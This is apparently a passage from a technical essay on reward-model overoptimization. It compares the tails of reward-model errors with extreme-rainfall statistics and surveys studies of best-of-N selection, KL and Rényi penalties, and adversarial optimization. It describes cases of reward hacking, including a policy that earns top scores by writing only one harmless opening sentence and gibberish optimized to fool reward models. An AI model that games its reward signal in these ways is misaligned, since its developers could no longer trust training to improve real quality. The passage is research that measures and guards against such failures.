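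Coles and Pericchi reanalysed the data from before the disaster. *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards* (Sisson, Pericchi and Coles, 2005) gives the return period of the 1999 rainfall under successive models.

| Model, fitted to data from before the disaster | Best-fitting parameters | Averaged over parameter uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, annual maxima | 17,600,000 years | 2,170,000 years |
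| Shape left open, annual maxima | 4,280 years | 660 years |
| Shape left open, daily data, no seasons | not given | 260 years |
| Shape left open, daily data, two seasons | not given | 130 years |

Leaving the shape open cut the return period by a factor of about 4,000. A planner told to expect such a storm once in 4,280 years would probably still have ignored it. The next reduction came from averaging the storm's probability over all plausible parameter values. If a storm is equally likely to be a one-in-1,000 or a one-in-a-million event, its average annual probability is about one in 2,000, and nearly all of that comes from the heavier-tailed possibility. The last two rows also use daily values from 1961 onward, and the final one separates wet and dry seasons. At a return period of 130 years, the chance of at least one such storm in 50 years is about a third.

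Coles and Pericchi chose their model knowing what had happened, so we can't know whether they would have chosen it in 1998. Sueveges and Davison (2012), in *A case study of a "Dragon-King"*, also blame how the standard models treat clusters of rare events, since the heavy rain lasted from 14 to 16 December.

Studying a site because a disaster happened there also exaggerates how badly models fail in general. But this selection can't explain a return period of 17.6 million years. If 15,000 stations each had 50 years of independent data, we would expect about 175 events at least as rare as one in 4,280 years, but only 0.04 at least as rare as one in 17.6 million.

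### What pooling assumes

If we fix the shape parameter ξ at the pooled value of 0.15 and adjust the Gumbel fit's location and scale with Koutsoyiannis's formulas, the return period of the Vargas storm falls from 17.6 million years to roughly 10,000. Data from other stations could therefore have removed most of the false confidence, but the storm would still have looked unlikely without a closer look at the local daily record.

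Pooling assumes that all stations have the same shape once their data are rescaled. Koutsoyiannis had evidence for this, but the larger 2013 study replaced the single value with a distribution of shapes. A station at the heavy end of that distribution would get extreme rainfall more often than the pooled value implies. Pooling also assumes that the station-years are nearly independent, but one storm that drenches ten neighboring gauges adds less information than ten separate storms. And if every station's estimate is biased in the same direction, as Paciorek and Cooley's results suggest for annual maxima, adding stations reduces the variance of the pooled estimate without removing the bias.

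Hydrologists still borrow shape-parameter estimates from one another's data. *Robust Parameter Estimation for Snow Load Induced by Annual Maximum Snow Accumulation* (2026) uses the 2013 distribution, along with other rainfall studies, to motivate a prior for the shape parameter of extreme snow loads. This stretches the assumption further, from rain at many stations to snow.

### Physical limits

The air can hold only so much water, which might seem to put a limit on rainfall. For decades, American engineers designed dams and nuclear plants for the "probable maximum precipitation", supposedly the most rain that could fall on an area in a given time. They estimated it by taking the worst recorded storms and calculating how much rain each would have dropped at the site if its moisture had been raised to a presumed maximum.

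These inputs also come from finite records. Koutsoyiannis objects that the highest dew point in 50 years of measurements isn't a physical limit. A different, statistical method put the probable maximum precipitation for Athens at 424 mm in a day. Fréchet-type fits to the Athens record give that amount a return period of 37,000 to 300,000 years, so under those models it is very rare but not impossible. Paciorek and Cooley recount that a 2024 US National Academies report proposed redefining probable maximum precipitation as a depth with an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded. Serinaldi and Kilsby likewise found no empirical support for an upper bound once they allowed for sampling error.

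Rainfall may still have a physical limit, and that limit could matter. Using 35 annual maxima from San Juan, Puerto Rico, Sisson and colleagues estimated the 1,000-year daily rainfall at 1,404 mm with a Bayesian model that left the tail's shape open, compared with 312 mm from the simplest Gumbel fit. Hydrologists told them that predictions on this scale might be physically unrealistic. Sisson and colleagues showed how to cut the distribution off at a known maximum, but advised against doing so when the maximum is unknown. A limit helps only if it lies within the range that matters, as with the finite number of possible chatbot responses.

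Physics has been more useful for suggesting the shape of the tail. Serinaldi and Kilsby cite Wilson and Toumi, who derived a stretched exponential from physical reasoning about how rainfall arises.

### Where the comparison with reward models breaks down

Chatbot developers can draw thousands of answers in an afternoon, while hydrologists must wait a year for each new annual maximum. But developers still have to judge how good each answer is, and they usually see only the proxy's score, whereas a rain gauge measures rainfall directly. Even gauges can fail when their readings matter most. One extreme event in Venezuela broke the recording equipment, and the next day's extreme rainfall went unrecorded.

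Cleaning the data is also riskier for a reward model. Before fitting, Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis deleted values that quality checks had flagged as suspiciously large, some possibly orders of magnitude above the next largest in the record. This is reasonable for rainfall, because such values are probably recording mistakes, but an absurdly high score from a reward model may be the failure that developers are looking for. Pooling data from different reward models is also harder to justify than pooling rainfall records, because rain obeys the same physics everywhere, while different reward models may not share a tail shape.

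Most importantly, underestimating a storm doesn't make it more likely to hit a dam. A one-in-10,000-year storm has a 1% chance of arriving in a century, whatever engineers believed. Optimization does make a proxy's errors more likely to turn up, because any search for high scores favors the answers that the proxy overrates.

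## Reward models measured on ordinary outputs

Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed, then checked whether real reward models give heavy-tailed scores. Most of the scores they sampled looked light-tailed. Later researchers worked with answers whose correctness they could check and found that, on some tasks, the highest-scoring answers were worse than average.

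### A first look at score tails

Kwa and colleagues chose two open reward models that had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a standard test. One was a small OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B, and the other was Starling 7B-alpha. Each scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 short texts that Llama 7B-chat, an ordinary chat model, wrote after five random tokens. The researchers examined the scores with histograms, quantile plots and the Hill estimator.

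The small model's scores for gibberish looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores for Llama's texts. For Llama's texts, the quantile plot against an exponential distribution bent downward, which indicates a tail lighter than exponential, and the Hill plot did not settle on a value. Kwa and colleagues interpreted the unsettled Hill plot as a lack of evidence for a heavy tail. That interpretation is fair, but Hill plots for some heavy-tailed distributions don't settle either.

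Starling's scores for gibberish did not show clearly whether the tail was light or heavy. The tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, one outlier stood apart on the exponential plot, and the Hill estimate stayed near 0.20 over part of its range. Such a small value suggests that the estimate is the reciprocal of the tail index, in which case 0.20 corresponds to a power law with a = 5. Kwa and colleagues gave this sample less weight because Llama is a more reasonable base policy than one that picks tokens at random.

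Random strings show the error more clearly than Llama's texts do, though. They are all about equally useless, so V hardly varies among them and nearly all the variation in their scores is error. Llama's texts are closer to what a chatbot would write, but their scores mix error with real differences in quality.

Even if they are interpreted perfectly, scores for 16,000 texts can miss a rare fault. If none of the texts triggers the fault, the 3/n bound shows only that it affects fewer than about one text in 5,300. The plots took about five hours on one graphics processor, so a company could easily score a sample a hundred times larger.

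Because sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, Kwa and colleagues also searched for them with an automated method that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise Starling's score. The sequences it found had modest scores and were extremely improbable under Llama. A policy that produced the best of them 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from Llama and gain only two or three hundredths of a point in average reward. (The printed formulas contain sign errors, but correcting them gives the printed totals.) A policy with the same divergence that produced only the highest-scoring two millionths of Llama's answers would gain far more.

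The search found nothing like the catastrophic policies in the theorems, but it covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a tail heavy enough to cause catastrophic Goodhart in some situations.

### From scores to errors

Kwa and colleagues measured the score U rather than the error X, but they treat a light-tailed score as strong evidence that the error is light-tailed. The exception is the unusual case where X and V are both heavy-tailed but cancel.

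Since X = U − V, an answer with an ordinary score can have an enormous error only if its true utility is enormously negative. Suppose a chatbot gives fluent medical advice that recommends a lethal dose, which is plausible for a system that can do serious harm. The reward model scores it like any other fluent answer, so nothing unusual appears in the distribution of U. But searching for high scores doesn't particularly favor such answers, because their scores are ordinary. These errors therefore matter more for the harm a chatbot does before optimization than for the harm that optimization adds.

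Score plots also can't show whether the errors fall mainly on good answers or bad ones, so someone has to check the answers to find out.

### A tail index for each prompt

Kwa and colleagues pooled all of Llama's texts into one distribution, whereas best-of-N compares answers to a single prompt. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated the tail separately for each prompt and used the estimate to decide how aggressively to select.

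They first rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1. A bounded score can't have a power-law tail, so they transform each rescaled score r into Z = 1/(1 − r), which grows without limit as r approaches 1. A score of 0.9 becomes 10, and a score of 0.99 becomes 100. They assume that the share of answers with Z above z falls as z^(−1/κ), and estimate κ by applying the Hill estimator to the K highest values:

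κ̂ = (1/K)·Σ ln( (1 − r₍K+1₎) / (1 − r₍ᵢ₎) ), summed over i = 1 to K.

If the five highest scores are 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.90, then with K = 4 the estimate is 0.86.

Hsu and colleagues call the tail heavy when κ is large, meaning that many answers score close to the maximum. At κ = 1, half of all answers score above half the maximum, while at κ = 0.1 only one in a thousand does. The score is bounded in both cases, so it is formally light-tailed, and a large κ isn't evidence of enormous errors.

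According to their bound on the utility lost through imperfect selection, selection should be cautious when κ is large and aggressive when it is small. Their method moves between weighting candidates in proportion to e^(r/λ) and weighting them in proportion to 1 + r/λ. With λ = 0.1, the exponential rule makes an answer scoring 0.9 about 55 times as likely as one scoring 0.5, compared with only 1.7 times under the linear rule.

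Hsu and colleagues drew 1,024 answers to each of 500 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday instructions. Their estimates of κ varied widely, from light to heavy by their definition, and they conclude that no single selection rule suits every prompt. Some of that variation is noise, because with K = 32, their usual choice for 1,024 answers, each estimate has a standard error of about 18%. Even if all 500 prompts had identical tails, the estimates would differ by up to a factor of about three.

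The estimate also depends on the maximum used for rescaling, and many reward models have no natural maximum. In the example above, raising the assumed maximum by 10% lowers the estimate from 0.86 to 0.32. Hsu and colleagues add that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 answers, and that a distribution with several peaks can distort it. Such peaks are likely when right and wrong answers form separate groups.

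They also tested selection directly on math and multiple-choice questions with known answers. As N grew, ordinary best-of-N often gained accuracy at first, then lost some of it while the proxy score kept rising. Their adaptive rule reached higher accuracy than the cautious one and avoided most of the later losses. On AlpacaFarm, the "true" reward was another reward model's score, so that part of the experiment compares two proxies.

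### Are the top-scoring answers any better?

Gui and colleagues measured utility at the top of the ranking, using tasks where software can check whether an answer is correct. Their statistic, tail excess, is the average utility of the top-ranked answers minus the average utility of all answers to the same prompts. With m(q) again standing for average utility at rank q, and m̄ for its overall average, the tail excess above rank τ is

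T = (1/(1 − τ))·∫ (m(q) − m̄) dq, integrated from q = τ to 1.

If 60% of a chatbot's programs work but only 50% of those the reward model scores in the top eighth do, the tail excess is −0.10, and a program picked at random is more likely to work than one picked from the top eighth. Like best-of-N, the tail excess uses only the ranks of the reward model's scores.

The data came from PPE, a public collection with 32 answers to each prompt from four base policies. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, 65 pairs in all, and computed tail excess for the top four answers of each 32. It was negative in six pairs, all on MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems. It was not negative in any of the 52 pairs from the other four tasks, which cover math, science, general knowledge and following instructions.

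For four of the reward models with negative tail excess on MBPP+, they report how much accuracy best-of-N lost.

| Reward model | Best N | Accuracy lost between the best N and N = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |

A best N of 1 means that any selection made the programs worse. Nemotron-340B is by far the largest of the four, so size alone didn't prevent the problem. Starling-7B appears to be the reward model whose scores for Llama's texts looked normal to Kwa and colleagues. The two studies used different texts, so their results don't contradict each other, but a developer who had relied on the plots would have had no warning that selection would make code worse.

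These failures occur in the top eighth of answers, so a developer could find them by checking 32 programs for each of a reasonable number of problems. They show that reward models can rank answers badly near the top, but they don't show how often a reward model that ranks well in the top eighth fails in the top millionth.

A second experiment covered answers further up the ranking. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose chat model, generated 256 answers to each of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and did the same for GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Four reward models scored the answers. When given both the question and the answer, none showed a statistically clear decline at any N up to 256.

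When the reward model Tulu-3 8B received only the answers to the MATH problems, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and fell by 6.0 points by N = 256. The tail excess in its top 1% changed from +0.054 to −0.031. Hiding the question while keeping the usual chat format produced no clear decline, so the missing question can't be the whole explanation. Gui and colleagues suspect that the changed format contributed. If so, a measurement of the top of the ranking may stop applying when a developer changes only the input format.

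### Simpler measures predict almost as well

Gui and colleagues also tested whether developers could use tail excess to decide when to limit N. They split the prompts for each of the 65 pairs in half, used one half to measure tail excess and choose a limit, and tested that limit on the other half. They then swapped the halves and repeated the process, for a total of 130 tests. The limit clearly helped in nine of them, eight on MBPP+ and one on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

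Gui and colleagues scored each predictor by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen test where the limit helped above one where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Tail excess scored 0.983, and ordinary rank accuracy, which measures how often a reward model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one, scored 0.972. The difference could easily be chance, so they reject the claim that average ranking quality can't predict these failures.

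With only nine successes, nearly all in code, even a crude predictor does well. A rule that flagged every MBPP+ test and nothing else would have an AUC of about 0.87. The experiment therefore shows that both measures can identify reward models that rank programs badly, but gives little evidence on whether they would detect a rare failure in an otherwise good reward model.

The spread of the highest scores, which a developer can compute without checking any answers, had an AUC of only 0.355. The confidence interval, 0.13 to 0.59, includes 0.5, so this measure may be no worse than guessing, but it was clearly worse than tail excess. This fits the earlier point that a developer can learn little about best-of-N from the tail of U alone, although Gui and colleagues tested only one simple measure of spread.

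### When wrong answers vary more than right ones

Yano and colleagues treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds have Gaussian scores, with means μ_r and μ_w and standard deviations σ_r and σ_w. The highest of n scores is near μ + σ√(2 ln n), so the means matter most when n is small and the standard deviations matter most when it is large. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with n and eventually falls toward zero. Setting the two maxima equal gives the approximate turning point:

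n* = exp( (μ_r − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_r)²) ).

No heavy tail is involved, just as in the simulations where bad answers had the noisiest scores.

Yano and colleagues tested how often real reward models meet these conditions. They used a public dataset with 10,000 answers to each problem, covering 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, with problems drawn from grade-school math, competition math, formal proofs and programming contests. They scored the answers with six highly ranked reward models.

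Right answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases they had both the higher average and the smaller variance, so under the Gaussian formula best-of-N would eventually fail in most cases. But "eventually" covers an enormous range. For the answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to grade-school problems, the published averages put the turning point at about 22 candidates for the reward model RAMO, 125 for Skywork-Qwen-8B and 10¹⁷ for Skywork-Llama-8B. (These averages cover many problems, so the turning points are only illustrative.)

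Such estimates also depend strongly on small differences between fitted curves. For Skywork-Llama-8B, lowering the variance of the wrong answers' scores from 28 to 27 moves the turning point from about 10¹⁷ to almost 10²⁴, though nobody plans a search of either size.

The scores of wrong answers are especially useful for studying the error. If an answer's utility is 1 when right and 0 when wrong, all wrong answers have the same V, so the distribution of their scores is the distribution of X among them. Yano and colleagues fitted nine families of distributions to the reward scores of competition-math answers from Pythia-12B, an older language model. For the reward model Skywork-Qwen-1.7B, a Gaussian passed a goodness-of-fit test on 23% of problems for wrong answers and 45% for right ones. No family passed on more than 45% of problems for wrong answers or 65% for right ones. The Gaussian is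 therefore a convenient approximation, and the shape of the error is still uncertain even within the sampled range.

The accuracy measurements don't depend on these fits. Averaged over all cases, accuracy with Skywork-Qwen-1.7B rose from 32.6% at N = 32 to 37.3% at N = 8,192, increasing at every doubling of N. Among the cases that Yano and colleagues class as reward hacking, it fell from 15.8% to 3.7%. They classed these cases by their declining accuracy, so the fall is expected, but it isn't visible in the overall average.

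They also propose a stopping rule that needs no correctness labels. It fits two Gaussians to a prompt's scores, assumes that the one with the higher mean represents correct answers, and stops once the estimated turning point has passed. At N = 8,192, the rule raised accuracy in the reward-hacking cases from 3.7% to 7.9%, left overall accuracy almost unchanged, and used 28% fewer candidates. Because it extrapolates from the fitted Gaussians, it can't account for a kind of error that hasn't yet appeared in the scores.

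### How far the searches went

| Study | What the researchers checked | Answers sampled | Largest N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | scores only | 30,000 random strings and 16,000 model-written texts | no best-of-N test |
| Gui and colleagues, PPE | correctness | 32 per prompt | 32 |
| Gui and colleagues, MATH and GSM8K | correctness | 256 per problem | 256 |
| Hsu and colleagues | correctness, or another model's score | 4,096 per prompt (12,600 on AlpacaFarm) | 1,024 |
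| Yano and colleagues | correctness | 10,000 per problem | 8,192 |

The largest budget, 8,192, is less informative than it looks because Yano and colleagues drew those candidates from a fixed pool of 10,000. The highest-scoring answer in the pool was therefore selected more than half the time, and the result for each problem at that budget depends mainly on one or two answers.

Across all problems, however, the dataset contains nearly 29 million answers. If one answer in a million triggered a fault that made a reward model rate it above everything else, the dataset would contain about 29 such answers, in about 1% of the cases. They would lower average accuracy by at most one percentage point, which would be easy to miss. A search through a million candidates for a single prompt would probably include at least one such answer.

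## Reward models under optimization

Every search in the previous section drew its candidates from the base policy, so it could find only errors that the base policy makes. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, which can then write answers that the base policy would almost never write. Even developers who knew the base policy's error distribution exactly, including its tail, could be badly wrong about the errors that training would produce.

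### A Gaussian error of 100 standard deviations

A reward model usually turns an answer into a long list of numbers, called features, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. Liu and colleagues give the length of this list as 4,096 for the language model LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. Suppose that over the base policy's answers the d features are independent standard Gaussians, and that the error is also a weighted sum of them:

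X = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d·z_d, with w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d² = 1.

Then X is exactly a standard Gaussian. Every plot of sampled errors would correctly suggest a light tail, and the largest error in a best-of-N search through a million candidates would be about 4.8, as expected for a Gaussian.

Now let d be 10,000 and let every weight be either 0.01 or −0.01. An answer's distance from the center of the feature space, √(z₁² + … + z_d²), is nearly always within two or three units of √d = 100. At a distance of 100, the error is largest when every feature is one standard deviation from its average in the direction that raises the error. Each feature then contributes 0.01, so the error is 100, or √d standard deviations. The distance and each feature's value are ordinary, but it is very unusual for all 10,000 features to deviate in the harmful direction, as if 10,000 coin tosses had all come up heads.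 The base policy makes an error of 100 or more about once in 10^2,174 answers.

Best-of-N will never find such an answer, but training can move toward it gradually. A policy that shifts the average features s units in the harmful direction has an average error of s and a KL divergence of s²/2 nats. An average error of 10 therefore requires 50 nats, and an average error of 100 requires 5,000. The earlier bound for sub-Gaussian errors shows that a policy with a KL divergence of K nats has an average error of at most √(2K), so a 10-nat limit keeps the average error below 4.5, regardless of the number of features.

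That protection lasts only while the limit is enforced. The summarization run without a KL penalty, described earlier, reached a divergence of 192.6, enough to allow an average error of about 20. Watching for answers far from the center wouldn't help much either, because at an average error of 10 the typical distance rises only from 100 to 100.5, which is within its ordinary variation.

Real features are neither independent nor Gaussian, and there may be no text that produces the worst combination. But the example requires only a small error in each of many weights, not a heavy tail or a hidden bug.

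### Which errors training can reach

Some errors are rare, but the base policy still produces them, such as a fault that affects one answer in a million. A training run that samples a million answers has a 63% chance of sampling the fault at least once and reinforcing it. In this case, the tail of the errors under the base policy does describe the errors that occur in training, and the developers' only problem is that their sample is too small.

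Other errors occur in outputs that the base policy effectively never produces. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a behavior can be possible but too rare to find with any practical amount of sampling. If a fault has a base probability of 10^−50, no practical sample or best-of-N search will include it. Yet a policy that triggered it every time would be only 115 nats from the base policy, less than the unpenalized summarization run reached, so the size of the divergence doesn't rule the fault out. Developers are safe from it mainly because training has no examples of it to reinforce, and they stay safe only if nothing else leads the policy to it.

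In the linear example, suppose all answers are equally good, so that differences in score are entirely error. In each round, the developers keep the top-scoring tenth of the answers and train the policy until its answers center on them, with the same spread as before. The average error rises by about 1.75 per round and passes 100 in the 57th. No round depends on finding an extremely rare answer, because each samples from the latest policy, which routinely makes errors that the original policy almost never made. The developers' original sample therefore no longer describes the policy they are using.

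Each round's policy is 1.5 nats from the previous round's, but the divergence from the base policy grows with the square of the number of rounds and reaches 5,000 nats. Limiting the size of each update therefore slows the policy's drift from the base policy but does not bound it.

Developers can check fresh answers as the policy changes. In this example, judging 30 answers per round would reveal the rising error almost immediately. That is far easier than certifying the base policy's tail out to 100 standard deviations. But someone has to judge the answers, and a fault that appears abruptly could still come to dominate them between two checks.

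### Low average error does not guarantee a good policy

Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model's accuracy on its training answers doesn't guarantee good behavior once optimization has changed the distribution of answers. A small example shows how large the gap between training accuracy and later behavior can be, and what would close it.

Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1. Under the base policy, 1% of answers are perfect, one in 10,000 is worthless (utility 0), and the rest have utility 0.5. The reward model scores every answer correctly except the worthless ones, which it scores at 1.1. The policy with the highest average score therefore gives only worthless answers. But under the base policy, the reward model's average error is only 0.00011, and a test on 1,000 answers would find no errors 90% of the time.

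A KL penalty helps if it is strong enough. The best policy under the penalized objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its base probability times e^(U/β), where U is the reward model's score and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.05, 7% of its answers are worthless and nearly all the others are perfect, which is much better than the base policy. With β = 0.01, 99.5% are worthless. The reward model and its average error are the same in both cases.

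Low average error does limit the loss of utility if no answer can become much more likely. Let ε be the average size of the error under the base policy, and suppose the developers pick the highest-scoring policy among those that make no answer more than C times as likely as the base policy does. The average error under any such policy is at most Cε, so the chosen policy's utility is within 2Cε of the best possible under the same cap. For a top-10% quantilizer in this example, the loss is at most 0.0022.

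Without a cap, the guarantee depends on the least likely answer. An answer with base probability q can have an error as large as ε/q without raising the average above ε. If every answer had a probability of at least one in 1,000, an average error of 0.00011 would limit every error to 0.11. But a chatbot has around 10^2,250 possible answers of 500 tokens, so some have probabilities below 10^−2,250, and no achievable average error would usefully limit the errors on those.

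### Rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as optimization continues. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used its labels on 100,000 comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

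The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score's gain followed

d·(α − β·d) for best-of-N, and d·(α − β·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty strength). Larger proxies and more comparisons made the decline smaller. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

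Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. This is encouraging for developers who want to extrapolate, but the test extended the range only from about 6 nats to 10, in one experimental setup.

Without a penalty, KL divergence in the reinforcement learning runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as in the 57-round example. A penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence, but not the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

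They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, since optimization moves the answers away from those the proxy learned from. With independent Gaussian errors, the gold score would have risen more slowly than the proxy score, but not fallen. Heavy-tailed errors aren't the only alternative, however, because a single change to the linear example also produces a decline.

Suppose a chatbot's answers vary in accuracy, a, and length, b, both independent standard Gaussians under the base policy. The score is a + b, because longer answers in the training data happened to be better. People actually care about accuracy and slightly dislike unusual lengths, so true utility is a − 0.05·b². The scores are exactly Gaussian, the error has a light tail, and the dislike of unusual lengths costs an ordinary answer only 0.05 on average. For the best policy under a KL limit of K, the gain in utility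 is

√K − 0.05·K,

which is the best-of-N formula with α = 1 and β = 0.05. The gain peaks at 5 when K is 100 nats and is back to zero at 400. Best-of-N would need about 10^45 candidates to reach its own peak, so a developer who tested this reward model only with best-of-N would see utility rise at every N they could afford.

### Bounded scores can fail too

If scores can't exceed 1 and utility can't fall below 0, no error can exceed 1, so the errors have a light tail. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Under Attack* that this guarantees little. They studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution rather than just the final answer, and used them to train a small language model on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. They trained it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each problem and reinforces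 those that score above the group's average.

One of the reward models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scores each step of a solution for correctness, and the solution's score was its lowest step score. Within 100 training steps, the average score reached the maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so it received the maximum score. The reward model's largest possible error was modest, but the policy triggered it on every problem.

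Tiwari and colleagues had earlier attacked the same reward model more directly, by searching for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise its scores for flawed solutions, and the search failed. The test used only eight solutions, but it suggests that a reward model can withstand one kind of optimization and fail completely under another.

A second reward model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, failed both tests. During training, the average score it gave rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. Rewording the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics removed 43% of the gain in score. The trained model could solve hardly any of these problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. Both reward models might have done better with easier problems.

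### Heavy tails imposed on purpose

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a heavy tail. Zhang and colleagues, whose bounds on Rényi-limited training appeared earlier, tried to isolate it by making the rewards heavy-tailed. They trained a policy based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, against a proxy based on the 0.5-billion-parameter version. A stronger reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, supplied the gold score but was not used in training.

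Before each update, they transformed the proxy's score r into

sign(r)·|r|^κ, with κ = 1, 6, 8 or 10.

With κ = 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes about 0.004. The order of the answers doesn't change, but a Gaussian score gets a heavy tail of the form e^(−x^(1/4)). Zhang and colleagues report that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so their experiment tests the effect of a heavy tail but gives no evidence that real reward models have one.

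GRPO training ran for up to 1,500 steps, with answers to 128 held-out prompts scored every ten steps. With a KL penalty and any κ above 1, the proxy score generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the base policy, while the gold score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the gold score typically rose and leveled off.

The theory predicts this result, but other explanations are possible. All the runs used the same penalty weight, and the Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than the KL divergence. The Rényi runs therefore penalized any given policy at least as heavily as KL would have, and part of their advantage may come from a stronger penalty. Standard GRPO also divides scores by the group's standard deviation. With four answers per prompt, as here, no answer can count as more than about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, however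 extreme its raw score. If these runs used standard GRPO, extreme scores had much less influence than in the theorems.

A further check added heavy-tailed noise to the rewards instead of transforming them. The gold score again leveled off under Rényi penalties, but the check included no run with a KL penalty for comparison.

In another experiment, the heavy tail arose without any transformation. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to find text that a leading reward model overrates. With a KL penalty, that model's scores kept rising while a second reward model's scores rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, both models' scores tended to rise together and then leveled off. This is better evidence that the choice of penalty matters outside artificial settings, although the second reward model was also a proxy and may be unreliable on text so unlike what people write.

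In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that a top-ranked reward model gave optimized gibberish an average score of 43.8, compared with 17.5 for reference answers and −3.4 for random tokens. If gibberish is worth no more than a reference answer, the model overrates it by at least 26 points relative to those answers. The low scores for random tokens suggest that sampling random strings, as Kwa and colleagues did with other reward models, would probably not have revealed these errors.

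The finding shows that very large errors exist outside ordinary samples, but not that the errors follow a power law or any other tail shape. A tail describes how likely the base policy is to make errors of each size, and an optimized search finds large errors without measuring how likely they are. In the linear example, a search could also find errors of 100 standard deviations, even though the tail is exactly Gaussian.

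### When optimization went better

*Explore or Converge?* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a method for training image generators against an automatic aesthetic score. Other quality measures largely held up while that score stayed below 7, though they declined slightly late in training. The paper credits its training method rather than the scorer, so the results don't show that the scorer's errors were small.

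Developers can also update the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback. If each of k rounds covers an equal share of the total distance d, and the formula's constants stay the same, the final gold score is β·d·ln k higher than with a single round. They did not test this prediction, and expected it to fail if the rounds were too short.

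*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that needs no new human labels. The method gives the reward model the policy's internal activations as an extra input and retrains a small part of the reward model after every policy update. Compared with ordinary training, this raised win rates by 5.2 to 8.0 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of everyday instructions, and by 6.3 points on summarization.

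These gains are useful, but the method can't easily correct a confident mistake. For each prompt, it labels the highest-scoring answer as better and the lowest-scoring answer as worse, then trains the reward model on those labels. If a bad answer gets the highest score, the update reinforces the error. The runs were also fairly short, with about 51,000 sampled answers for dialogue and a million for summarization.

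Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimization a given amount of human feedback can support. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward is at most

σ·√( 2·min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Even with p = 1, 300,000 comparisons support only about 13 nats of useful optimization. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, and making use of 50 nats would take more than 10^21 comparisons.

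Tests of the predicted dependence on M used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score closely followed the square root of ln M. The tests involved selecting or reweighting up to 8,192 base-policy answers per prompt, without training a policy, so they cover only errors on answers that the base policy itself produces.

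The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent Gaussians, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Reward models are useful because responses share features. If true reward were a weighted sum of 10,000 features, and there were enough comparisons to learn the weights accurately, training could keep improving true reward far beyond 13 nats. The ceiling may therefore be too low for real reward models. It also bounds only the gain, not how much utility a policy could lose by moving further.

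## Forecasting rare outputs and sampling them deliberately

The contamination proof rules out guarantees about events too rare to appear in a sample, but not good forecasts of them. Researchers have forecast rare language-model outputs from small samples and checked the forecasts against samples up to 900 times as large. They studied harmful answers rather than proxy errors, but the methods apply to any bad answer that developers can recognize.

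### Extrapolating from near misses

A query that gets a safe answer on one try may get a harmful one on another. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a query gets a harmful answer its elicitation probability, p. Developers who ask 1,000 queries once each and get only safe answers learn only that harmful answers are rare. Measuring p also tells them how likely each query is to get a harmful answer, and they can extrapolate from the highest probabilities.

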